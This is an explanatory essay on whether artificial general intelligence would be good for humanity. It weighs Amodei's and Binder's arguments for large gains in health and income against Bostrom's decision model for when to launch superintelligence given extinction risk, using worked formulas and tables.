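# Whether artificial general intelligence would be good for humanity, and how much immortality and settling the universe should count

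## What it means to ask whether AGI would be good

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as humans do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. OpenAI and other companies are trying to build such systems, and people disagree about whether they should. They disagree partly about the dangers, including the death of everyone, and partly about benefits nobody has yet seen, such as lives lasting centuries and a civilisation spread across the universe. If those benefits are real, they are so large that they can outweigh everything else in a calculation, so whether AGI would be good depends heavily on how much they should count.

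### What AGI is, and how close AI has come

Researchers do not agree on a definition of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tries to make this measurable. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and speed, and gives each a tenth of the score. The division comes from psychometrics, the science of testing human minds. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

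Some critics object to defining AGI by comparison with humans. According to *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), people differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools that "human-level" has no fixed reference point. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general. These objections matter more for deciding when AGI has arrived than for deciding whether it would be good. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom declines to define AGI or superintelligence precisely, because his argument does not depend on the exact threshold. The large benefits require AI that can do the research and run the projects that would produce them. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes such AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize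 winner in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

In December 2026 the strongest systems meet parts of that description. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he found it working with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments, and volunteers confirmed it within a day, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI performance on everyday research is less even. In October OpenAI's agents finished, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take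 a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their estimated success rate ranged from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Models also lag in judgment. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

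By this section's definition, AGI probably does not exist yet. The Riemann proof would not raise the score that Hendrycks and colleagues compute, since GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. But the gap is closing quickly. In METR's original chart, the length of task that models can complete, measured in human working time, doubled every four months. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human timings could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher.

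### Four questions inside one

Whether AGI would be good depends on at least four things: who it should be good for, what it is compared with, who controls it, and whether we judge the expected outcome or only the outcome if all goes well. Two people can give opposite answers without contradicting each other if they make different assumptions about these.

Whether AGI would be good depends partly on who gains from it. Mironov (2026), in *Motivations and incentives around AGI*, imagines a button that summons AGI, with a 20% chance that everyone dies and an 80% chance of great prosperity. An ordinary person who presses it risks death for a share of the prosperity. A ruler or chief executive whom the AGI will obey runs the same risk, but may also win lasting power over the world. Pressing the button could therefore be a reasonable bet for the ruler even if it is a terrible one for everyone else.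 "Humanity" is also ambiguous because it can mean the people now alive or everyone who will ever live.

The answer depends just as much on what AGI is compared with. Without AGI, people would keep dying of disease, ageing and other causes, which Bostrom says now kill 170,000 people a day. Comparing AGI now with no AGI ever means counting all the deaths it might have prevented, for as long as they continue. If the alternative is AGI in fifteen years, only the deaths it might have prevented in those years count, and they must be weighed against any safety gained by waiting.

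Control involves alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or humanity intend. Those two sets of goals may differ. Mironov splits the aligned futures into one where AGI serves the values of all humanity and one where it serves an elite, while everyone else's labour loses its worth. An engineer could count both as technical successes. This is why OpenAI says of its own project that, for AGI to benefit everyone, "it must be democratically governed".

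As for expectation, Amodei says openly that he is describing the world with powerful AI "if everything goes *right*". That is a fair subject, but it cannot settle whether to build powerful AI, because people can only choose to make the attempt, not how it turns out.

This is why "an aligned AGI would be good" and "building AGI now is good" can come apart. Let G be the value of a world with aligned AGI, B the value of the world if the attempt fails, p the chance of success, and A the value of the best alternative. The claim about aligned AGI is only that G > A. The claim about building now is that

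pG + (1 − p)B > A.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth G = 100, failure is worth 0, and a world that never builds AGI is worth 40. With an even chance of success, building now is worth 50, which beats never building. Suppose also that ten years of safety work would raise the chance of success to 90%, but the delay would lose a tenth of the benefit. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 90 = 81, so building now is a mistake, even though aligned AGI is as desirable as before. Some people hold views of this kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a worldwide ban of unlimited duration on advanced AI, yet Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

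The term B also covers more than one kind of failure. Extinction risk from AI, often written P(doom), is the probability that AI kills everyone. Existential risk also includes a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If AGI kept a dictator in power forever, that could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Estimates of the two risks can therefore differ a lot, so an estimate of one can't be used for the other.

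### Three classes of benefit

The claimed benefits differ in size, in how speculative they are, and in who would receive them. The most familiar are faster gains in health, knowledge and income. Most of the five areas Amodei picks out are of this kind: physical health, mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning. The reason to expect so much from a single technology is that general intelligence helps its owner acquire other abilities, as it did with medicine, farming and industry. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) calls it a "meta-capability" in this sense, even though the paper questions its value on evolutionary grounds.

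Radical life extension means slowing, stopping or reversing ageing so that people live far beyond today's maximum lifespan. In one sense it continues ordinary medicine, but it needs to be considered separately because it would add so many more years of life. A cure for one cancer adds some years to some lives, whereas an end to ageing would multiply the length of nearly all of them.

The question also covers the settlement of the universe by humans, their descendants or minds that run on computers. Most of the value of settlement would lie in lives that have not begun and might never begin. Amodei deliberately avoids discussing space and uploaded minds because he worries that such talk carries unstated assumptions about what future is desirable and makes people take the whole subject less seriously. He does not argue that they are impossible.

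Ending ageing, the second of these benefits, would not make people immortal, though it is often called immortality, because accidents, violence and some diseases would remain. In rich countries a healthy person in their early twenties has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year. Bostrom supposes that rejuvenation medicine could hold everyone at that rate permanently. Since 1/0.0007 is about 1,400, people would then live about another 1,400 years on average. Their chance of living another 1,000 years would be about 50%, and their chance of living another 5,000 about 3%. Under any constant risk, however small, everyone eventually dies. Living for ever would require a yearly risk of zero, or one that kept falling fast enough to leave some chance of never dying. Arguments about whether it would be good to live for ever may therefore not apply to a life of 1,400 years, and vice versa.

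### How to weigh benefits against risks

How much each class counts depends first on whose lives we count. On the person-affecting view, we judge an outcome by what it does for people who exist or will exist whatever we do. Bostrom's model counts only people now alive. On the impersonal view, the good lives of people who may or may not come to exist also add to an outcome's value.

A rough calculation shows how far apart the two views are. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is a little under 0.8% of a population of eight billion. Suppose, generously, that AGI would prevent all of those deaths. If only present people count, and each death counts the same, then delaying AGI by a year is justified when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 of a percentage point. On the impersonal view, extinction also removes every later generation, so a far smaller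 reduction would justify the delay. Familiar gains and longer lives matter on both views, while settling the universe gets nearly all of its weight from the impersonal view.

The next issue is risk. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a person with 40 years left to live is offered a treatment that kills one patient in ten and doubles the remaining life of the other nine. The expected number of years is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72, which is 32 more than the person has now, yet many people would refuse. Bostrom describes a riskier choice, a coin flip between doubled life and immediate death, and thinks few would accept it even with a small bonus added.

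One explanation is diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further unit of a good, such as income or years of life, adds less value than the one before. Ten more years mean more to someone who would otherwise have 30 than to someone who would otherwise have 1,390. Economists often model this by valuing x years at x raised to the power 1 − γ, where a larger γ (gamma) means extra years lose value faster. Bostrom sets γ at 0.26, which he describes as typical of the health-economics literature.

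Another explanation is discounting. A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which future benefits count for less than present ones. Here it should express only a preference for sooner over later, because the model already includes the chance of dying before the benefit arrives. At 3% a year, 40 years are worth about 23 present years and 80 years are worth about 30, because the added decades all come at the end. Even an unending life is worth only about 33, so a modest discount rate removes almost all of immortality's advantage over an ordinary long life.

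The table gives the highest risk of death at which doubling a 40-year remaining lifespan is still worth it, counting immediate death as zero.

| How the person values future years | Highest acceptable risk of death |
|---|---|
| Every year counts the same | 50% |
| Diminishing utility, γ = 0.26 | 40% |
| Diminishing utility, γ = 0.5 | 29% |
| 3% discount rate, no diminishing utility | 23% |
| Diminishing utility, γ = 0.85 | 10% |

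A person who turns down the treatment at a 10% risk is thus much more cautious than the typical figure implies. Researchers derive that figure from smaller choices about health, so it may understate how cautious people are about risking their whole lives. Or the person may refuse for reasons that have little to do with the number of years, such as children to raise, work to finish or dread of dying next week. If people value extra years so little, centuries of life cannot justify much risk from AGI. If they refuse because of what they would leave behind, the comparison changes, since an AGI that killed everyone would kill their children too.

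### Five positions

Some people, including Amodei, expect very large gains in health, knowledge and income and see the risks as the main obstacle. Bostrom argues in a 2026 paper that people now alive should accept a considerable risk of extinction for the chance of much longer and better lives. In his older "astronomical waste" argument, he takes the impersonal view and puts safety before speed, because a universe full of good lives is worth a long wait. Opponents such as Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger is too great for any of these benefits to justify building AGI. Others would give immortality and space settlement little weight and judge AGI by what it does for people living ordinary lives on Earth.

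## The case for large benefits in health, knowledge and income

Someone can expect AGI to do enormous good without believing in immortality or space travel. The more familiar case is that AI able to think as well as the best scientists would speed up research. If it could also run machines, the number of workers would no longer limit what an economy can produce.

### A century of science in a decade

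Amodei made this case in October 2024, in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He leaves out space and uploaded minds (human minds copied into software), partly to avoid their "sci-fi" associations. He also thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle but probably won't happen within ten years of powerful AI, the period his essay covers. He worries that AI companies sound like propagandists when they praise their own technology. That concern applies to his essay too, since he runs an AI company. He calls his forecasts guesses.

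Amodei starts from what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of powerful AI that can work separately or together. He finds it implausible that this would transform the world within days, as some people predict, with each AI building a better one. He expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks that experiments and new hardware would still take time. He finds it just as implausible that powerful AI would add very little, as others predict, because a shortage of data or the slowness of society already holds progress back. He can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster.

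To find an answer between the two, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. Amodei similarly asks how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, and what else limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. The limits he suggests are the speed of the physical world (cells take days to grow, for example), the availability of good data, the complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Only the laws of physics are absolute, and he expects AI to find ways around much of the rest over time, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces a slower one on animals.

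The argument is most detailed for biology, where Amodei used to do research. He imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, directs lab robots or human staff and invents new methods, as well as analysing data. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries made about once a year, often new tools for measuring or altering living things. If a lack of talent limits these discoveries, more talent should bring more of them.

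Amodei has some evidence that it is. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. And because many of these discoveries do not depend on one another, AI could pursue them at the same time. Amodei guesses that AI would make them at least ten times as often, which would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also expect about a century of technical progress in a decade if AI takes over the work of researchers.

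Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in a decade, but very sceptical of 100 years in one year, even though both are a hundred times the normal pace. This is because some experiments have to follow others, and a single year leaves no time to repeat them.

Slow testing delays new treatments, while a shortage of testing capacity limits how many arrive each year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every new treatment needs ten years of research and then ten years of testing. If AI cuts the research to one year, the first treatments arrive after eleven years instead of twenty, which is less than twice as fast. If AI also finds ten times as many promising treatments, and hospitals can test them all at once, ten times as many will arrive every year from then on. But if hospitals can run only as many trials as they do today, the number of new treatments barely rises, although their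 quality may.

Amodei mostly treats clinical trials as a delay that will shrink. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of survival, and researchers need a huge study to detect an effect that small. Drugs that work very well get through faster, as the mRNA vaccines for COVID did when regulators approved them in nine months. He is partly right, because the number of patients needed to detect an effect falls roughly with the square of its size, so a drug that works five times as well needs about a twenty-fifth as many. But a larger effect does not help much with detecting rare side effects, or with testing drugs for slow diseases, where doctors have to wait years to see any result. Amodei also assumes that AI will find much better drugs, which is part of what he is trying to show.

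If he is right, most infectious diseases, cancers and genetic diseases would become preventable or curable within a decade or so of powerful AI, and people would live longer. He applies the same reasoning to mental illness and expects most of it to become preventable or curable.

He is less confident that AI can end poverty than that it can invent treatments, because economies depend on human choices and institutions. He sees no strong reason to think AI will advance peace and democracy by default, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance, and he wants a coalition of democracies to keep the lead in AI. He thinks people would still find meaning in activities that AI does better, just as most people now enjoy things they are not the best in the world at. He is more worried about how they would earn a living. In the long run he expects AI to become so cheap and capable that the present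 economy no longer makes sense, and he suspects that even a large universal basic income would be only a small part of the solution.

### An economy that builds its own workers

The argument for much higher incomes starts from the fact that an economy can build more machines but not more people, so a country that doubled its factories tomorrow would have nobody to staff the new ones. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, works out what would happen if that limit disappeared. He assumes no superintelligence and no new technology beyond AGI itself.

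He first argues that AGI would bring capable robots. An AI that could do every job now done at a computer would have to master spatial reasoning and real-time control, the skills needed to control a robot. He thinks the hardware is already good enough. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so a machine can do skilled work if whoever controls it is competent. Robots would also be cheap. If a $30,000 robot ran day and night and replaced a worker who costs $30 an hour, it would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

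Binder uses input-output tables to estimate how fast such an economy could grow. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s to record what each industry buys from every other. The US government's 2017 tables cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry holds. Binder replaces the workers with robots and computer chips. He then uses the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow by reinvesting its output.

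An economy with one industry shows how the method works. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that machines worth 70 produce output worth 100 a year. Materials and energy use up 45 of that, and replacing worn-out machines takes 5, which leaves a surplus of 50. If all of the surplus becomes new machines, then

growth rate = surplus ÷ machines = 50 ÷ 70 ≈ 71% a year.

Growing continuously at that rate, the economy doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.71, or about one year. It can keep doubling because the new machines include the workers that run them. The version with 402 industries uses tables in place of single numbers, and a computer searches for the mix of industries that lets all of them grow together as fast as possible.

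Binder finds that output would double roughly every year. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of total output. Output would still double in well under two years allowing for construction time, and every 20 months if the economy reinvested only half its output. These figures measure physical output, such as steel, electricity and houses. Binder does not convert them into GDP, because goods would become so cheap that today's prices would no longer mean much.

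The yearly doubling applies to an economy that has already automated everything. Today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them, so growth would be slower at first. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which he thinks would be possible within a decade or so of full automation.

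Some researchers expect even faster growth. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages in which AI first directs human workers, then runs robot factories, and finally uses nanotechnology. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. Binder's figure is more useful because it comes from existing factories, while weekly doubling depends on technology nobody has built yet.

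Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables can show how fast a fully automated economy could copy itself, but not whether every step in mining, building and repair will be automated, or whether governments will allow it. Binder expects that some government would always allow it, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and any country that refused would fall far behind one that agreed.

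Another objection is that earlier transformative technologies arrived without explosive growth, as the sceptic points out in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth. This is only weak evidence against Binder's argument, because none of those technologies could replace workers in general. It is a better reason to doubt that AI will cause explosive growth while it can do only part of the work.

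### What AI has achieved so far

AI's clearest success is in mathematics. By August 2026 Binder could cite original AI proofs on long-standing open problems, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. These results support the claim that AI can contribute to discoveries that people had failed to make for generations. But mathematics has almost none of the obstacles on Amodei's list. A proof needs no cells, patients or permits, and even the Riemann proof took only a day to check. Being equally good at biology would not be enough for AI to make progress there as quickly.

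Proteins are a better test of his argument, because somebody has to make them and see whether they work. In November 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, a report on tests of proteins that its general-purpose models helped design. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, with at least one success for every target.

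The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), compares this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model. The figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. GPT-6 did better at changing existing molecules. When it redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, 128 of 182 new sequences attached to their targets. OpenAI's newest internal model scored 43.7% on a computer benchmark, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but nobody has yet confirmed those designs in a laboratory.

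It is impressive that a general-purpose model comes this close to a specialised one, and it fits Amodei's picture of an AI that can do most of a biologist's work. But attaching to a target is an early step towards a drug. His forecast also depends mainly on discoveries such as new ways to edit genes, rather than better protein designs. The claim that AI could make those discoveries ten times as often is still untested.

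*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that the gains from AI tools shrank at each stage between writing code and releasing a product. This result is for developers who used all the types of tools studied, from autocomplete, which suggests the next lines of code, to agents that work alone on a task. The paper covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer one year earlier, which kept secret users of the same tools out of the comparison group.

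| What the researchers counted | Change after adopting all the AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times as many |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 2.5 times as many |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times as many |
| Releases | 1.3 times as many |

The 180% increase in coding activity therefore led to only a 30% increase in releases. Demirer and his co-authors also looked at four large app stores. The number of new apps rose from the middle of 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may need longer to find good ones, and the data do not show which.

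The GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues did not assign the tools at random, although there is experimental evidence that simple tools help. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) found in three randomised trials with 4,867 developers that autocomplete raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. The GitHub study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and it can judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. The tools it measures are improving quickly. But it reveals a problem that most benchmarks would miss, because they measure only how well AI does one stage of the work.

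### Delays and bottlenecks

Demirer and his co-authors explain the shrinking gains with the "weak-link" hypothesis, which holds that the slowest necessary step limits the whole process. AI writes code, but people still have to review it and decide what to release. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other.

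A simplified version with a single stage shows how much this matters. Let C be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, and let both start at 1. If they have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for illustration, then

output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Raising the amount of code (C) to 2.8 while human effort (H) stays at 1 increases output by only 24%. Even an infinite amount of code would increase it by 26%. Doubling human effort as well would double this upper limit on output, so the result depends heavily on whether people can move to the work that AI cannot do.

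Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers whom AI had freed from the other 19 could all switch to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. He expects AI to have learned the last task too by then. This is convincing for work that most people can learn quickly. But if the remaining task is judging whether a new drug is safe, a former lorry driver can't simply take it over, and producing twenty times as much of everything else won't get more drugs approved.

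In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on delay. They class AI with electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, and they expect its effects to unfold over decades. In slides of the same title based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products that use it, and the slow process of people and organisations adapting to those products. A model can do very well on a test without anyone having built a useful product from it. Similarly, factories gained little from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor, and the large gains came only when owners redesigned their factories around electric power.

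Binder thinks this comparison fits AGI badly because a factory had to change its layout to suit electric motors, whereas an AGI could take instructions much as a new employee does. He also notes that people have taken up generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet. By the end of 2024, programmers were writing about a third of new software functions in the United States with AI's help, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Yet only experienced programmers became more productive, although the less experienced used AI more, which suggests that people can adopt a tool long before they benefit much from it.

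Narayanan has kept to his view as AI has improved. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says that the framework holds unless there is a future break with the past, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but he denies that any achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He and Binder disagree partly because Narayanan is describing systems that organisations have to learn to use, while Binder assumes a system that can already do the whole job. In December 2026 the evidence from software fits Narayanan's description better, as one would expect on either view if AGI has not arrived.

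If slow adoption only postpones the benefits, it does not reduce them much in the long run. Binder calls a few years of delay a rounding error, because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable when forecasting economic history, but less reasonable for a sick person who may die before the cure arrives.

### Cures and food that do not reach the poor

Many people die of diseases that doctors already know how to prevent or treat, and many go hungry although the world grows enough food. One objection is therefore that new cures and larger harvests would not help them, because poor people mainly lack money, working clinics and honest government, which a cleverer scientist does not supply.

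Amodei acknowledges that the benefits of AI may not reach everyone. He notes that income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched rich countries and did little for poor ones. He also sees obstacles in corruption, which is both a cause and a result of poverty, and in people who may refuse treatments that work.

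Amodei's main reply is that medicine has a better record of reaching people than most technologies. Smallpox has been eradicated. Mobile phones, once a luxury, also became cheap enough for most people to own one. Some inventions also need much less from local institutions. A health service has to find and treat malaria patients year after year, but scientists could release mosquitoes that cannot carry the disease. Amodei is optimistic that AI's medical advances would reach poor countries quickly, and he is hopeful but not confident about their economies.

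Even in Amodei's best case, poor countries would take some time to catch up with the United States. Several East Asian economies grew about 10% a year in the late twentieth century. In his best case, better economic decisions and the spread of new technology would each add about that much in poor countries, for a total of 20%. If income per person grew at 10% a year, it would take 38 years to rise from $2,000 to $75,000. At 20% it would take 20 years, by which time the United States would presumably be richer still.

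Despite this objection, AGI could still make the poor better off. A drug that costs a few cents and works after one dose will reach people who would never get a costly course of hospital treatment. But the objection does affect how much credit AGI should get. Where a cure already exists and only money or political will is missing, governments could save lives without AGI and its risks. The benefits that depend on AGI are cures that nobody would otherwise have found in time and cost reductions that nobody could otherwise have achieved.

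Binder agrees that the largest obstacles would be political once machines could make enough for everyone, but he thinks automation could also make the politics worse. Governments have listened to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, and a government with automated factories and weapons would need them much less. Rulers who get their revenue from oil can often ignore their people already, and Binder warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

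## The case for accepting risk for the sake of people now alive

If AGI would cure diseases that doctors can't cure today, some people will die because it came too late. Bostrom starts from this point in his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds it. Bostrom answers that everyone will also die "if nobody builds it", though more slowly, at the present rate of 170,000 deaths a day. Refusing superintelligence therefore doesn't make anyone safe, so he asks which of two dangerous courses would give people now alive longer and better lives.

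Bostrom takes the person-affecting view and limits himself to what he calls "mundane" considerations, those that most educated people today would not find outlandish. He leaves out aliens, the possibility that we live in a computer simulation, and the moral claims of digital minds (minds that run on computers). He thinks these matters are important, but they are harder to handle and would obscure some simpler points.

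### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for some months, with a small daily risk of dying that adds up. The operation carries a much larger risk of dying at once, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many healthy years. Bostrom thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which some opponents use and in which a healthy person risks death for no good reason.

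Whether the patient should have the operation depends on how they feel about risk, how much they care about years far in the future, how much better they would feel afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon will be available later. Bostrom adds the equivalent of each factor to his models, one at a time.

### Launching now or never

In the simplest model there are only two options: launch superintelligence today or never launch it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly the gap between world life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, they have the 1,400 years that Bostrom assumes rejuvenation medicine could provide. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

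(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97.1%.

The limit is so high because 40 years is only a thirty-fifth of 1,400. If AGI added just 20 years, for example because ageing proved too hard to stop, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would drop to 33%. If life after AGI were better, with each year worth two of today's, the two limits would rise to 98.6% and 67%.

Bostrom denies that this makes a 97% risk acceptable. The calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise, and it leaves out most of what people care about when they take risks. It also leaves out the option of launching later, which most people who worry about AI would choose.

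### How long to wait

The patient might put off the operation until surgeons have a safer method, at the risk of dying first. To model this, Bostrom assumes that people die at a constant yearly rate m0 = 1/40 before launch and m1 = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at p0 and falls as safety research advances, so that after t years it is p0·e^(−rt). If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105. A person's expected remaining years are then

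E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt)) × 1/m1.

The first term is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives the risk at which to launch,

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r),

and the delay needed to reach it,

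t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)].

If the risk is already below p*, the best delay is zero.

The rule comes from comparing what waiting one more year would gain and lose. Suppose the risk is 50% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points. Meanwhile 2.5% of people die, and a launch would have had an even chance of saving them, so waiting loses about 1.25 points. The gain is clearly larger, so it is better to wait. At a risk of 10%, waiting another year gains only 1 point and loses 2.25, so it is better to launch. The gain and loss are equal when the risk is 18.6%.

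A starting risk of 20% means waiting about eight months, and one of 50% means waiting 9.4 years, during which about a fifth of the people now alive would die. Waiting is still better on average for the whole group, because it raises their life expectancy from 700 years to about 910.

The table shows how the answer changes with the speed of safety research.

| Risk removed each year | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 95% |
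|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | None | None | None |
| 0.1% | 93.4% | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader who rebuilt the model found the slip, and the formula confirms the correction.)

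When safety research is fast, it is worth waiting for a much lower risk, because each month of waiting reduces the risk more. The waits are still short, because fast research reaches that lower risk sooner. When research achieves almost nothing, waiting is mostly pointless and people might as well accept the risk now. The longest waits come when the danger is very high and safety research is slow but not useless.

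The case for launching AGI soon depends on AGI slowing ageing a great deal, but immortality adds almost nothing to that case. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the launch threshold is 15.3% if people would live another 200 years, 18.6% if they would live another 1,400, and 19.2% if they would never die. The threshold changes little because a person who dies while waiting loses the same future as a person whom the launch kills, so making that future longer increases both losses. But if AGI added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 6.4%, and a starting risk of 20% would call for a wait of nearly 11 years.

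The death rate before launch matters much more, and Bostrom's figure is too high for short delays. He derives 2.5% a year from average remaining life expectancy, as if a child and an 80-year-old were equally likely to die next year. The actual rate is a little under 0.8% today and will rise only gradually as the people now alive age. Putting 0.8% into the formula lowers the launch threshold from 18.6% to about 6%, and a starting risk of 20% then justifies waiting roughly ten years instead of eight months. Most of Bostrom's other waits would grow too, because he uses 2.5% everywhere except where he deliberately changes the death rate.

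### Discounting, better lives and caution

So far, a year of life centuries from now has counted as much as next year. At a 3% discount rate, the 1,400 years of life expected after a successful launch count as about 33, and the 40 years people already expect count as about 18. If the only choice is to launch now or never, the highest risk they should accept falls from 97% to 44%. The best delays also get longer. In the most extreme cases the formula gives delays of several centuries, so no one now alive would live to see the launch.

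The prospect of better lives after AGI, by contrast, favors launching sooner, since each year of delay is a year spent in worse conditions. Bostrom finds that this effect is limited. If life after AGI were unimaginably good, people would care about almost nothing except their chance of reaching it, and a reckless launch could ruin that chance. With a 3% discount rate, a starting risk of 50% and safety work that reduces the risk by 10% a year, even infinitely good lives would justify waiting about three and a half years.

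The effect of discounting depends on how good life after AGI would be. If it would be about as good as life now, discounting favours delay because it gives less weight to the centuries to come. If it would be far better, discounting favours an earlier launch because impatient people want that better life sooner.

Bostrom then adds diminishing marginal utility, with γ at 0.26, which makes people more cautious. The table compares the versions, assuming safety work removes 10% of the risk each year.

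| How people value the years | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count the same | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 15.1% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, life after AGI twice as good | 24.7% | None | 6.7 years |
| 3% discount rate, life after AGI ten times as good | 32.4% | None | 4.1 years |
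| 3% discount rate, life twice as good, γ = 0.26 | 18% to 21% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

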